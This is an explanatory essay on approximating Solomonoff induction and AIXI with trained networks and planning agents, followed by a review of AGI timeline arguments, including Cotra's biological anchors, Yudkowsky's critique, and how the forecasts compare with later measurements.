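"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" also reports a side experiment that suggested a different approach. A predictor learned from the actions that the search had chosen in the cheese maze, and its predictions replaced the random actions in later simulations. The agent then played noticeably better.

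### Training a predictor on random programs

Later work used training to find the algorithm. Suppose a neural network is trained to predict tosses from many coins, with every bias equally common. Each training sequence comes from one coin, whose bias the network isn't given. A Bayesian mixture over the biases achieves the lowest average loss, and after 7 heads in 10 tosses it gives the next head a probability of 8/12. A network that reaches the lowest possible loss must make the same forecast. Although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into the network and its parameters are fixed after training, it adapts to each new coin as the tosses come in. It is an amortised predictor, because the computation needed to work out how to learn is done during training.

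The same reasoning applies to any collection of sources. The best possible network matches the mixture that weights each source by its frequency in training. If the sources are random programs, the mixture approaches Solomonoff's.

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried this with a programming language of seven instructions, in which every string of instructions is a valid program. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed up to 256 symbols. Most random programs print nothing of interest, so the researchers sampled from a distribution that produced interesting ones 137 times as often. They proved that changing the distribution still yields a universal prior, as long as the new distribution is computable and gives every program a nonzero probability.

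The researchers trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes. These included transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. They trained each network on 64 million sequences. Besides data from random programs, they used data from suffix trees like those MC-AIXI-CTW learns and from 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string, for comparison.

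The suffix trees provide the clearest test, because context-tree weighting gives the best possible forecasts for them. The largest transformer matched that method, and the largest LSTM came close. Training had produced a procedure as good as the one Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens designed by hand, even though the networks were never shown theirs.

The results for random programs are harder to interpret because nobody can compute Solomonoff's forecasts. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead used an upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor, based on a shortened version of the program that had printed each sequence. Every network's loss was below this bound, although none had access to the program. But the bound is loose, since many other programs print the same sequence and each one lowers the predictor's loss. Larger networks did better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to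 predict. Transformers trained only on random programs also became slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks.

All the networks were trained on sequences of at most 256 symbols. When Grau-Moya and colleagues tested them on sequences of 1,024, the LSTMs did best and the transformers failed. Solomonoff's predictor, by contrast, only improves as a sequence gets longer. The transformers had learned to imitate its forecasts at the lengths they were trained on, but had not learned a procedure that worked on longer sequences.

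### How good is almost optimal?

Real training never reaches the lowest possible loss, and Li and Teng (2026) show in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that even a very small gap can matter a great deal. Suppose that under the ideal mixture only about one sequence in a million begins with a certain 30 bits. A predictor could copy the mixture everywhere else but treat the 10,000 bits after that opening as coin flips. This would add at most 10,000 bits of loss in one case out of a million, or about 0.01 bits on average, which is too little to notice in training. If the sequence after the opening follows a rule with a weight of about one in a million, the exact mixture loses at most about 20 bits on it in total, while the approximate predictor learns nothing for 10,000 bits.

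If the predictor's average loss is η bits above the minimum, its extra error in an environment with weight w can be as large as about η/w. Under the universal prior, w halves with each extra bit of complexity, so the worst-case error grows exponentially with complexity. The weighted average of the extra error across environments is only about η. Li and Teng suggest that this contrast helps explain why models can do very well on benchmarks and badly on unusual problems. They prove that such failures are possible, but experiments are needed to find out how often trained networks have them. Based on the theorem, they propose adding training data for tasks that are important but rare. If no environment is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the error is at most proportional to log C + Cη.

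### Letting the predictor do the planning

An agent has to choose actions as well as make predictions. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, which predicts its own later actions as well as the environment's percepts, so it needs to choose only its next action, assuming it will then behave as predicted. Since it keeps choosing the best next action, its behaviour improves, and so do its predictions.

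Yegon Kim and Juho Lee go further in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. For each available action, their agent, AIQI, predicts the total discounted reward over the next H cycles instead of predicting percepts, and it takes the action with the highest prediction. With four possible actions, it makes four predictions and doesn't search a tree. Most practical systems that learn from reward also estimate the value of actions directly, but every earlier universal agent with a proof of optimality used a model of the environment.

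Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, learns the true return of an action only H cycles later. It therefore rotates among at least H separate predictors, so that all the rewards from a predictor's last prediction have arrived before it makes its next one.

With suitable settings, AIQI provably gets within any chosen distance ε of the best that an agent could do from the same position, and stays there. AIXI has no such guarantee when ε is below 1/4, and neither does any other agent that never acts at random. AIQI gets this guarantee by acting at random in a small fraction of cycles, forever. As with BayesExp, the guarantee does not rule out the agent exploring its way into a trap. The proof also assumes that AIQI's hypotheses include the true distribution of its own returns, a grain of truth of the kind that requires a reflective oracle.

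This moves nearly all the computation into prediction, which engineers have learned to approximate by training large networks. It doesn't reduce the total computation, because a universal predictor of returns is no easier to compute than a universal predictor of percepts.

### Two readings of large language models

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, says that training a large language model to predict internet text can be viewed as approximating universal compression with limited resources, and that the approximation improves with scale. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a standard encoding method turns any predictor into a compressor that uses about as many bits as the predictor's total loss. People produce text by calculating, arguing, programming and telling stories, so a model has to work out which process is producing a passage to predict it well. The paper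 says that AIXI's recipe for turning such a predictor into a general agent would add explicit planning. It describes two questions as open: how far current agent software does this, and how far models learn to do it when developers train them on rewards.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this reading. Networks match exact Bayesian forecasts where these can be calculated. Models trained on text can also compress other kinds of data at competitive rates, which would be surprising if they had only memorised facts about words. The review suggests such models may be among the most practical approximations of Solomonoff's predictor so far.

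On the other side, Falck and colleagues, whose work the review discusses, found that leading language models systematically violate a condition of Bayesian forecasting. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian forecaster cannot expect its own forecast to rise or fall on average. In the coin example, the forecast after 7 heads in 10 tosses is 2/3. Another head would raise it to 9/13 and a tail would lower it to 8/13, but weighted by their probabilities, these average 2/3. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only for a network with the lowest possible loss. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it also means that we cannot tell from the theorem alone how a particular model will behave.

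The models also differ from Solomonoff's predictor in where their hypotheses come from. Solomonoff's list contains every program before any data arrive, whereas a trained network's hypotheses depend on its training data and on what its architecture can represent. According to the review, if a task had no weight in training, no prompt can make even an ideally trained network settle on it.

A second reading gives most of the credit to gradient descent, the transformer, fast hardware and human writing. *From AGI to ASI* supports this reading, granting that universal AI theory is arguably not the main driver of modern AI. The concession is somewhat more credible because Hutter and Shane Legg, who did much to build that theory, co-wrote the paper. They also allow that engineers may build superintelligent systems before anyone unites the theory with practice. *Large Language Models are Shannon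 Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the first reading in its title, and argues that self-improvement is not near without methods that construct symbolic models.

The second reading is clearly more accurate as history. Even the training objective did not come from Solomonoff, because minimising this kind of loss is the same as maximising likelihood, which statisticians have done since the 1920s. No one could have derived the transformer from AIXI's equation, or used the equation to predict that transformers would fail on longer sequences where LSTMs did not. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out another reason that human data matter. A random program could in principle print the works of Shakespeare, but the chance is negligible. Books, code and conversations already contain information about what people want done, which a universal prior on an arbitrary machine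 does not.

The first reading can still be right about what the models compute. It explains why training on one simple objective with varied data produces a system that learns new tasks from a few examples, and why more varied data help. It explains much less about which abilities a given model will have. Context-tree weighting is also a Bayesian mixture with a preference for simplicity, but it could not have learned to hold a conversation. The models and context-tree weighting differ in the class of patterns each can learn with a practical amount of compute, and researchers found the better class by experiment.

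### Bennett's criticism of simplicity

Some critics doubt that simplicity was the right goal. Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, sorts approaches to AI by what they maximise. AIXI belongs to "simp-maxing", which prefers the simplest hypothesis, while language models came from "scale-maxing", which adds compute, data and parameters. Bennett argues that hardware originally developed for computer games made language models possible.

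Bennett's main objection is that simplicity is a property of a description, not of what the description does. A program's length depends on the machine that interprets it, so a claim about how well software will perform means little without details of the hardware and surroundings. Bennett calls ignoring this dependence "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body. Bennett instead proposes choosing the hypothesis that restricts behaviour least while still meeting the requirements. On this view, simple hypotheses often generalise well only because a system with limited room for descriptions tends to use its short ones for weak, widely applicable constraints.

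Leike and Hutter's bad priors support the point about machines for agents that act, but the point is weaker for predictors. The contrast between scale and simplicity is also less sharp than Bennett's labels suggest. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks are biased towards simple functions even before training, so a network with billions of parameters may still be biased towards simple patterns. Some of the apparent success of scale could therefore come from a bias towards simplicity that nobody deliberately built in.

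Bennett also predicted that scaled-up models such as GPT-4 would always struggle with novelty, because novel cases by definition have few examples. The results that *From AGI to ASI* lists for 2026 count against this, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum computing. They do not address Bennett's separate complaint that such models need far too much data and energy. AIXI sets the standard for learning from little data, but the methods that came closest to its breadth used vastly more data than any person ever sees.

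## The argument from compute and knowledge to AI timelines

Better methods and bigger computers both helped to produce today's language models, and each can partly make up for a lack of the other. Anyone forecasting the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks, has to allow for both. *Required compute*, written R(k), is the least compute with which builders who have knowledge k could produce AGI. More knowledge can lower R(k) but can't raise it, because builders can always ignore a method that doesn't help.

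### Three estimates

AIXI is the extreme case of little knowledge and unlimited compute. Its equation and the definitions behind it fit on about a page. Builders who had only that page would know what to compute, but they could not run exact AIXI with any finite amount of compute.

AI builders could try to rerun evolution if they knew how to simulate simple animals and a world in which cleverer animals leave more offspring. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, cites from memory an estimate that this would take about 10^43 operations, which someone on the internet made around 2006 by adding up the work of all the brains that lived before modern humans. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra arrived at a similar figure, 10^41, which the blogger Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). Animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds, about 10^20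 of them are alive at any moment, and the average one, roughly a nematode worm, performs about 10^5 operations per second. Both totals include only the computation inside nervous systems, so simulating the animals' bodies and surroundings would take more. Aaronson also warned that evolution may have been lucky, in which case a single rerun might fail.

The best-known estimate of the human brain's computing power comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec started from the retina, whose computations scientists understand unusually well, and scaled up to about 10^13 operations per second for the whole brain. This is a rate, while the evolutionary figure is a total, so it measures how large a machine must be to run a mind at normal speed, not how much computation it takes to create one. At this rate, 10^9 seconds, or about 30 years, takes 10^22 operations. A machine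 that learned as people do would need that much computation if it already had the brain's innate structure, which evolution took far more computation to find.

The compute of one human brain is not necessarily the minimum for AI. Yudkowsky is confident that a good enough designer could manage with less, and he imagines a "Textbook from the Future" that would explain how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. Such a computer performed around 10^8 operations per second, a hundred thousand times fewer than Moravec's estimate for the brain. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to divide its work among billions of slow parts. A fast processor can simulate many slow ones by taking their steps in turn, but the reverse isn't generally possible.

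Yudkowsky adds that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum for its computation. This is weaker evidence, because hardware that wastes energy can still run an efficient algorithm. The commenter Jacob Cannell also disputes that biology is so wasteful.

These estimates don't lie along a single scale of knowledge, since someone can know AIXI's equation without knowing how to simulate worms. It is better to think of k as a set of methods, and of R(k) as the least compute that any working method in the set requires.

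### Yudkowsky's three factors

Yudkowsky's essay is a dialogue with a series of forecasters who tried to date AGI from biology. Its central argument has five steps:

1. AGI becomes possible when available compute reaches required compute.
2. Required compute depends on what the builders know.
3. Available compute has grown steadily, so forecasters can graph it and extend the line.
4. Nobody can graph how the relevant knowledge grows, and nobody knows how much compute each level of knowledge would require.
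5. Therefore, a graph of available compute cannot show when AGI will arrive.

If A(t) is the compute available in year t and k(t) is the knowledge available then, the date is the first year in which A(t) ≥ R(k(t)). Forecasters can estimate A(t), but they know neither the function R nor how k changes over time.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with a joke that every 18 months, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point. Even if this were an exact law, we couldn't use it to predict a date, because nobody knows the minimum IQ today. We would know only that the danger was growing. Similarly, he thinks we can predict that AGI will arrive eventually, but not when. Human brains show that the problem has a solution, and available compute is rising while required compute is falling, so at some point there should be enough.

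Yudkowsky says Moravec predicted AGI for about 2010, when supercomputers would match the brain. Supercomputers reached 10^13 operations per second in 2008, without producing AGI. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls this an uncharitable reading. In the passage Christiano found, Moravec predicts only that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough computing power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, looked through Moravec's book and found a forecast that machines would surpass people within about 50 years. Christiano and Kokotajlo seem to be right about Moravec, but Yudkowsky's argument still applies to anyone who infers the date of AGI from the date of the hardware.

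Yudkowsky also rejects the underlying comparison between brains and computers. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI would arrive in the year engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. We can see that this would be absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that we fail to notice only because we don't know how either a brain or a future AGI turns computation into thought.

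Yudkowsky does offer a less misleading way to use the biological figures. Suppose AI researchers in 1960 had been given an enormous but finite computer. They knew so little that their quickest route to AGI might have been a huge evolutionary contest among programs, requiring about 10^43 operations. Researchers now have gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. Yudkowsky reckons that this has cut the computation required by about ten orders of magnitude, moving it from the amount used by evolution towards the amount used by one brain. He expects further discoveries to reduce it further, but doesn't think anyone can predict when those discoveries will come.

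AIXI fits as the limiting case of this argument, though the essay does not mention it. If the 1960 researchers had known Hutter's equation and had a hypercomputer that could complete infinite computations, they could have run the equation and would not have needed the contest. They would still have had to choose a prior and a reward. Alexander makes the connection explicitly, saying that people who have no idea what they are doing could rerun evolution, and people in an even worse position could run AIXI. On this view, learning how to build a mind means finding ways to do, with less compute, something that was already possible in principle.

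Alexander also tells a story about the opposite mistake. A Victorian scientist notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will do so once they are as big as the Moon. The largest ship in 1858 was about 200 metres long, and ships were doubling in length every 18 years. The scientist puts the Moon's size at 350 kilometres, about a tenth of the true figure. Reaching that length would take just under 11 doublings, so the scientist predicts that space travel will begin in 2052, a careful extrapolation that doesn't account for rockets.

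### Cotra's biological anchors

That year was a joke that mocked the most detailed forecast of this kind, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). Cotra wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. The report tried to estimate when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It estimates how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, how quickly better methods would lower that amount, and when someone could afford the compute still needed.

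For neural networks, Cotra uses the formula

training compute = F × H × N.

F is the number of operations the trained system performs per second of thinking. Cotra's central value is 10^16, ten times a central estimate for the brain. H is the effective horizon, roughly how many seconds of activity the system must complete before it can learn whether it did well. N is the number of such periods needed for training, which grows with the system's number of parameters. Cotra puts the parameter count at about 3 × 10^14.

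Alexander rounds the result to H × 10^30 operations, which implies about 10^14 training periods. A system that can learn from each second of activity would need 10^30 operations, and one that had to finish a year-long project before learning anything would need about 30 million times as many. Cotra calls H the biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from a second to several years plausible. Answering customer service calls probably has a short horizon, because a system can often judge a reply without waiting for the end of the call. Skills that evolution shaped over whole generations might need a much longer horizon.

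Cotra considers three other ways to estimate the computation needed for training. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs while growing up, about 10^24 operations if the brain performs 10^15 per second, though Cotra's median is much higher. The genome anchor assumes that training only has to find about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, roughly 750 million. The evolution anchor uses the total computation performed by all animals over evolutionary history. The next table gives Cotra's median for each anchor and the assumptions about algorithmic progress.

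| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Years for better methods to halve this | Operations needed by 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 | 10^26 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 3 | 3 × 10^29 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 | 3 × 10^30 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2 | 3 × 10^31 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 2 | 10^34 | 15% |
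| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 | 10^36 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90 per cent. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra keeps the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

Cotra therefore does include a falling compute requirement. Cotra based the rates mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra chose slower rates than this because progress is easier on such a narrow, well-understood task. The model replaces the unknown path of R(k(t)), which Yudkowsky says nobody can draw, with a steady decline that levels off after two to five orders of magnitude.

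On the medium-horizon anchor, for example, training would have required 3 × 10^34 operations in 2020. If this requirement halves every two years, it falls a thousandfold by 2040 and then stays at 3 × 10^31. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, and Cotra expected this to double every 2.5 years, reaching 10^20 by 2045. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached a ceiling of 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. For the United States in 2045, with 3 per cent annual growth, that ceiling would be about $440 billion, enough for 4.4 × 10^31 operations. On this anchor, training would become affordable in about 2044.

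Combining all the anchors gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

Alexander gave more weight to the lifetime and evolution anchors, lowered the spending ceiling to 0.1 per cent of output, and assumed a slower fall in hardware prices and faster algorithmic progress. Together, these changes moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065, partly because some of them cancel out but more because the model assumes exponential growth. Once spending reaches its ceiling, a tenfold error in required compute shifts the date by about three and a half years while methods are still improving at the faster rate, and by seven or eight years after methods stop improving. The stable median therefore shows that Cotra's conclusion doesn't depend on small details, but not that the anchors measure the right thing.

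Yudkowsky argues, against Cotra, that new algorithms do more than reduce the compute a task requires. If advances in knowledge halve that requirement every two to three years, the methods of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the program that beat a world-class player in 2016. Yudkowsky doesn't believe this. In 2006, researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers, and the standard methods had no way to turn that much extra compute into better play.

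### Bounds instead of dates

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, agrees that nobody will build transformative AI in the way Cotra's calculation assumes. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he treats the calculation as a limit on how late transformative AI is likely to arrive. If one method would work with C operations, then R(k) is at most C, and better methods can only bring the date forward. Once developers can afford to run C operations, a lack of compute can no longer explain why nobody has built the system.

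Karnofsky thought that by 2060 the world would be "swimming in compute", with enough for almost any training run that Cotra's neural-network anchors require. By 2100, developers might be able to pay for as many operations as all animal brains have ever performed. They would also have had decades to overcome other obstacles, such as finding suitable data and training environments. From this, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Karnofsky deliberately shifted these estimates towards later dates, on the view that anyone making such a dramatic prediction has a burden of proof.

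The upper bound holds only if the compute-heavy method would reach human level. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, and suspected that a GPT-style network scaled to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky replied that something close to the existing architecture was a strong contender, especially with decades to improve it. This disagreement about what more compute would do matters more than any of the biological figures.

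In the essay, the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy also raises an internal difficulty with Yudkowsky's position. If Cotra's method would work, the compute it requires is an upper bound on what AGI needs, which provides some information. If it wouldn't, Yudkowsky can't infer from the model that AGI will come sooner than Cotra expects. Yudkowsky concedes some of this. He says that the biological calculation reveals very little about dates, and that he has other reasons for expecting AGI sooner.

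Karnofsky finds it hard to see how the evolutionary total could be irrelevant, because human researchers should be able to use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. That argument strongly supports treating 10^43 as a rough ceiling, once we add the computation needed to simulate an environment, but only weakly supports treating it as a central estimate. Karnofsky accepts criticism of using it as a central estimate.

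Karnofsky also answers the argument about watts. He says a forecast based on power would be interesting if AI had improved systematically as it used more power, had reached insect-like abilities at about the power of an insect, and had begun to succeed at vision and speech as it approached the power of a human brain. He thinks this pattern roughly holds for computation. That makes compute a better guide than power, but it does not determine how much compute AGI needs, because a method can improve steadily with compute over a wide range and still need a thousand times more than a brain, or a thousand times less.

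### Does hardware bring knowledge with it?

Yudkowsky treats hardware and knowledge as separate factors, but faster hardware also helps researchers discover better methods. This is the main point of the most popular comment on Yudkowsky's essay, by Carl Shulman, an independent researcher. More compute lets researchers run more experiments, and makes it worth developing methods that would have been useless on older machines. Compute has grown by many orders of magnitude, and the number of people working on AI by only a few. Shulman concludes that hardware accounts for more of the progress, particularly if we count the software it made possible. A forecast should therefore consider compute, labour and time, but focus mostly on compute.

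Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment theory, replies that knowledge can grow even if the number of researchers stays constant, because they can make new discoveries every year. Labour therefore determines how fast knowledge grows, not how much of it there is. Kosoy also asks whether more compute could replace new methods. For example, she asks whether alpha-beta pruning could match AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of extra compute, and whether Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple scripts, could match GPT-3 at any scale.

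The researcher Mark Xu answers that each method makes good use of extra compute only within a certain range, above which more compute adds little. Old and new methods may perform about equally well on small machines, and the main advantage of a new method is that it keeps improving on larger ones. If researchers usually find a suitable method soon after the hardware arrives, progress will follow hardware fairly closely, even though it depends on new ideas.

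Kosoy accepts that this could justify using biology as an upper bound. If evolution found the best available method, people should be able to match it with the same compute, and if it found a worse one, they should need less. But Kosoy does not see how Xu's account supports the neural-network anchors, to which Cotra gives most of the weight. Those anchors extend the methods of 2020 to a network the size of a brain. On Xu's account, such methods may stop improving well before they reach that size, and their successors may use compute completely differently. Kosoy also doubts that a smooth relation between compute and performance would hold from one method to the next.

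Christiano, also replying to Yudkowsky's essay, uses tests of old and new chess programs to consider what it would have taken to win the 1995 computer chess championship. Modern software would have won with about 50 times less compute than the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware contributed more by this measure. Software contributed far more if the goal is to play at the standard of 2015, because a program from 1995 basically can't reach that standard with any amount of compute.

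How much better knowledge lowers the required compute, R(k), depends on the target level of play. For a level that the old program could reach, it lowered R(k) by a factor of 50. For a level that the old program could not reach in practice, no such factor exists, because there is no usable starting figure. Studies of algorithmic progress like Hernandez and Brown's necessarily cover only the first case, since they measure how much less compute newer methods need to reach a level that an old method has already reached. No method had reached AGI by 2020, so the rate these studies measure may not apply to it.

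Kosoy asks what "the amount of 2020-style compute needed for AGI" means if the methods of 2020 could never produce AGI. A later framework from Open Philanthropy defines the quantity more exactly. Suppose experts from 2020 were given an enormous amount of compute and two to five years to experiment and design a training run. The required compute is the amount with which they would succeed. This definition makes the quantity meaningful, but the experts would learn a great deal in those years, so it measures what the knowledge of 2020 could quickly become with vastly more compute. That is closer to Shulman's picture than to a fixed k. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* notes that Cotra's model still allows for the possibility that no amount of compute would have been enough.

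### Three inferences about dates

People draw conflicting conclusions from all this. Some say that since AIXI already specifies an ideal agent, only compute is missing, and that compute is growing fast enough to make AGI near. Suppose the largest computation anyone can afford is 10^27 operations and that this grows tenfold every year, much faster than the 3.75-fold growth that Genewein and colleagues' estimates imply. Reaching 10^120 operations would take

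120 − 27 = 93 years.

By then, the computation would match Lloyd's estimate of 10^120 operations for the whole history of the observable universe, so growth would have had to stop much earlier. That many operations would still not cover one cycle of AIXItl with 400-bit programs, even without the setup. For one-megabyte programs, the same growth would have to continue for about 2.4 million years.

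Brute-force AIXI therefore gives no useful upper bound on the date of AGI. Under the same assumptions, we would reach the evolutionary figure of 10^43 operations in only 16 years. Both approaches would produce intelligence with little understanding of how minds work, but the compute they need differs by 77 orders of magnitude. The claim that "only compute is missing" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the method that would use the compute.

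AGI could be close even if insight is missing, because the insight might not take long to find. The amount of missing knowledge doesn't determine how long the discovery will take, since 33 well-chosen bits can shorten a blind search by ten orders of magnitude. Outsiders are also bad at judging how close a discovery is. Yudkowsky notes that two years before the first aeroplane flight, and two years before the first nuclear weapon, some people were saying it was fifty years away. And builders may not need the insight if they can use more compute instead, as they did when they trained language models without a theory of conversation.

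A weaker version of this inference is sound. If existing methods would stop short of human level at any scale, more hardware alone won't produce AGI. New methods would have to be found first, but we can't infer from this how long that will take.

Yudkowsky's argument still allows some conclusions about dates, because compute grows so quickly. Suppose someone believes that the required compute lies between 10^24 operations, from the simple lifetime calculation, and 10^41, from the evolutionary one, and considers each factor of ten equally likely. Every tenfold increase in compute within that range then has about a 6 per cent chance of passing the requirement. At 3.75-fold growth a year, compute would cross the whole range in about 30 years. Despite uncertainty spanning 17 orders of magnitude, this person can therefore expect AGI within decades of compute reaching the bottom of the range.

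Yudkowsky would deny that biology justifies the range, and the calculation depends on that range. If the requirement could equally well be 10^60, most of the probability moves past any date we can project from hardware trends. If a few new ideas could bring the requirement below 10^24, hardware may already be sufficient.

Being less certain also doesn't necessarily mean expecting AGI later. A character in Yudkowsky's dialogue argues that a humble forecaster should spread the probability over more years and so move the median further away. Yudkowsky replies that a forecast with a median 50,000 years from now is spread very widely, but implies only about a 1 per cent chance of AGI in the next thousand years, which is a very confident claim.

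If a particular method would reach human level with a certain amount of compute, and spending continues to grow, hardware trends indicate roughly when someone could afford that compute. Estimating how likely the method is to reach human level with that much compute requires evidence about the method itself, such as whether it keeps improving as developers scale it up.

### More speed and more intelligence

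All these forecasts assume that people do the research. Yudkowsky says he raised this with the futurist Ray Kurzweil at a talk in about 2004. Kurzweil expected human-level AI in the 2020s and then several more decades of steady improvement in hardware. Yudkowsky asked why the trend would stay the same once the chips were designed by machines that thought thousands of times faster than people. Kurzweil answered that the machines' faster research would keep the trend on track. Yudkowsky thought this treated the trend as a cause, when it was a result of human engineers working at human speed.

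The simplest argument for an acceleration considers only computer speed. Suppose researchers double the speed of computers every two years. If they then hand the work over to simulated researchers running on those computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doublings after the handover take two years in total, by which point the speed would be infinite. Physical limits would stop this long before then, but the process could still be very fast.

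In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter separates this explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. If a simulated society and its whole surroundings ran twice as fast, its members would notice no change, except that the outside world would seem to slow down. They would have the same thoughts and make the same mistakes. Outside observers would see more work done per year, but the work would be no cleverer.

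The Legg–Hutter score reflects this distinction. In AIXI's framework, the environment waits for each action, so an agent that runs the same program twice as fast gets the same score. Real environments can change while an agent is computing, so speed can raise its reward, as in Russell and Subramanian's mail-sorting example. Extra compute can thus let an agent finish the same computation sooner or do a better one, such as a deeper search in chess. The second use requires a method that can turn more compute into better decisions.

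AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, so intelligence in that sense has an upper limit, and Hutter considers the possibility that improvement would level off instead of exploding. But the limit may be so far above human level that it would make no practical difference for a very long time, and the theory doesn't establish where people fall on the scale.

Machine researchers no cleverer than people could still shorten timelines if they worked through ideas much faster, because k(t) would grow faster and required compute would fall sooner. How much sooner depends on how much of AI research consists of thinking. If Shulman is right that progress comes largely from experiments that need a lot of compute, fast researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results.

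## How the timeline argument has fared against the record

AGI has not arrived, so nobody can yet check Cotra's date, but six years of measurements now exist for the growth rates behind it. Scott Alexander, who explained the forecast in 2022, revisited it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He found that most of the inputs were nearly correct, but one was so far off that it made the date about twenty years later than most forecasters now expect.

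### Cotra's inputs

Alexander relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, which compares the growth rates in Cotra's model, and in an updated model that Tom Davidson published in 2023, with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson came close on how fast spending would grow and how fast computation would get cheaper, so they more or less predicted the boom in data centres. They made a small error by ignoring that developers might run each training job for longer. They also expected better algorithms to make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, whereas Epoch puts the annual gain at 200 per cent, a tripling.

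*Effective compute* is the compute that developers use multiplied by the efficiency of their algorithms. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. If their forecast included a factor of 1.3 from algorithms, they expected physical compute to grow about 2.8-fold a year, and it grew 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms therefore account for about three quarters of the gap between forecast and actual growth.

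Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. Her main source, Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, implies a 1.7-fold gain each year. Using that rate unchanged would still have removed less than a third of the error. Alexander blames the rest on the choice of task. Measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between an easy task, where researchers have already found the obvious improvements, and a hard one at the frontier.

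The next table shows roughly how much the growth rate matters. It starts from the about 10^23 operations it took to train GPT-3 in 2020 and gives the year in which effective compute would reach each of Cotra's anchors if growth never slowed.

| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 methods | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 2034 | 2028 |
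| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 2039 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra's median was 2052, partly because her model assumes that growth slows once spending reaches its ceiling and algorithms stop improving. Davidson's version, which adds the effect of AI on AI research, gave 2043. When Crox put Epoch's rates into it, the result was 2030. Cotra's original forecast gave a date that early a probability of less than 10 per cent.

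Alexander remarks that 2030 fits what people now expect, but this is weak support because models like this one helped to form those expectations. Very little of the table has been tested. On these figures, developers passed the lifetime anchor in about 2025 without producing AGI, which counts against that anchor, though Cotra gave it only 5 per cent of the weight. Alexander also considers the short-horizon anchor refuted, since models can already do most tasks that take a person a few seconds. But Cotra's horizon is the time a system must wait in training to learn whether it did well, not the length of the tasks it can finish. The compute for that anchor is also still about two years away.

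Some critics had already noticed this weakness. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model, though elaborate, depended on one or two numbers, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost in passing. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also objected that the model used single values for the most important growth rates, when using ranges would have made early dates more probable.

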